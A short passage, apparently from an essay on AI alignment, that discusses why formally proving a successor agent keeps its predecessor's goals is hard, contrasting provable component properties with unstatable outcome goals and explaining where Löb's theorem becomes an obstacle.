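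Mathematics also has a precise standard of success. Before a checker could certify that a successor would keep its predecessor's goals, someone would have to express those goals as a formal statement about everything the successor might do in the world. Engineers can formally state and prove some properties of components, such as that a program always finishes within a given time or never runs code without a valid signature. But nobody knows how to state "this change will lead to good outcomes" in a form that Lean could check.

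Even with such a statement, the agent would have to find a proof about its successor's particular program. It could then check and rely on such proofs case by case, as a mathematician does. Löb's theorem would be an obstacle only if the agent tried to skip this work by arguing that its successor must be right because it reasons the same way.
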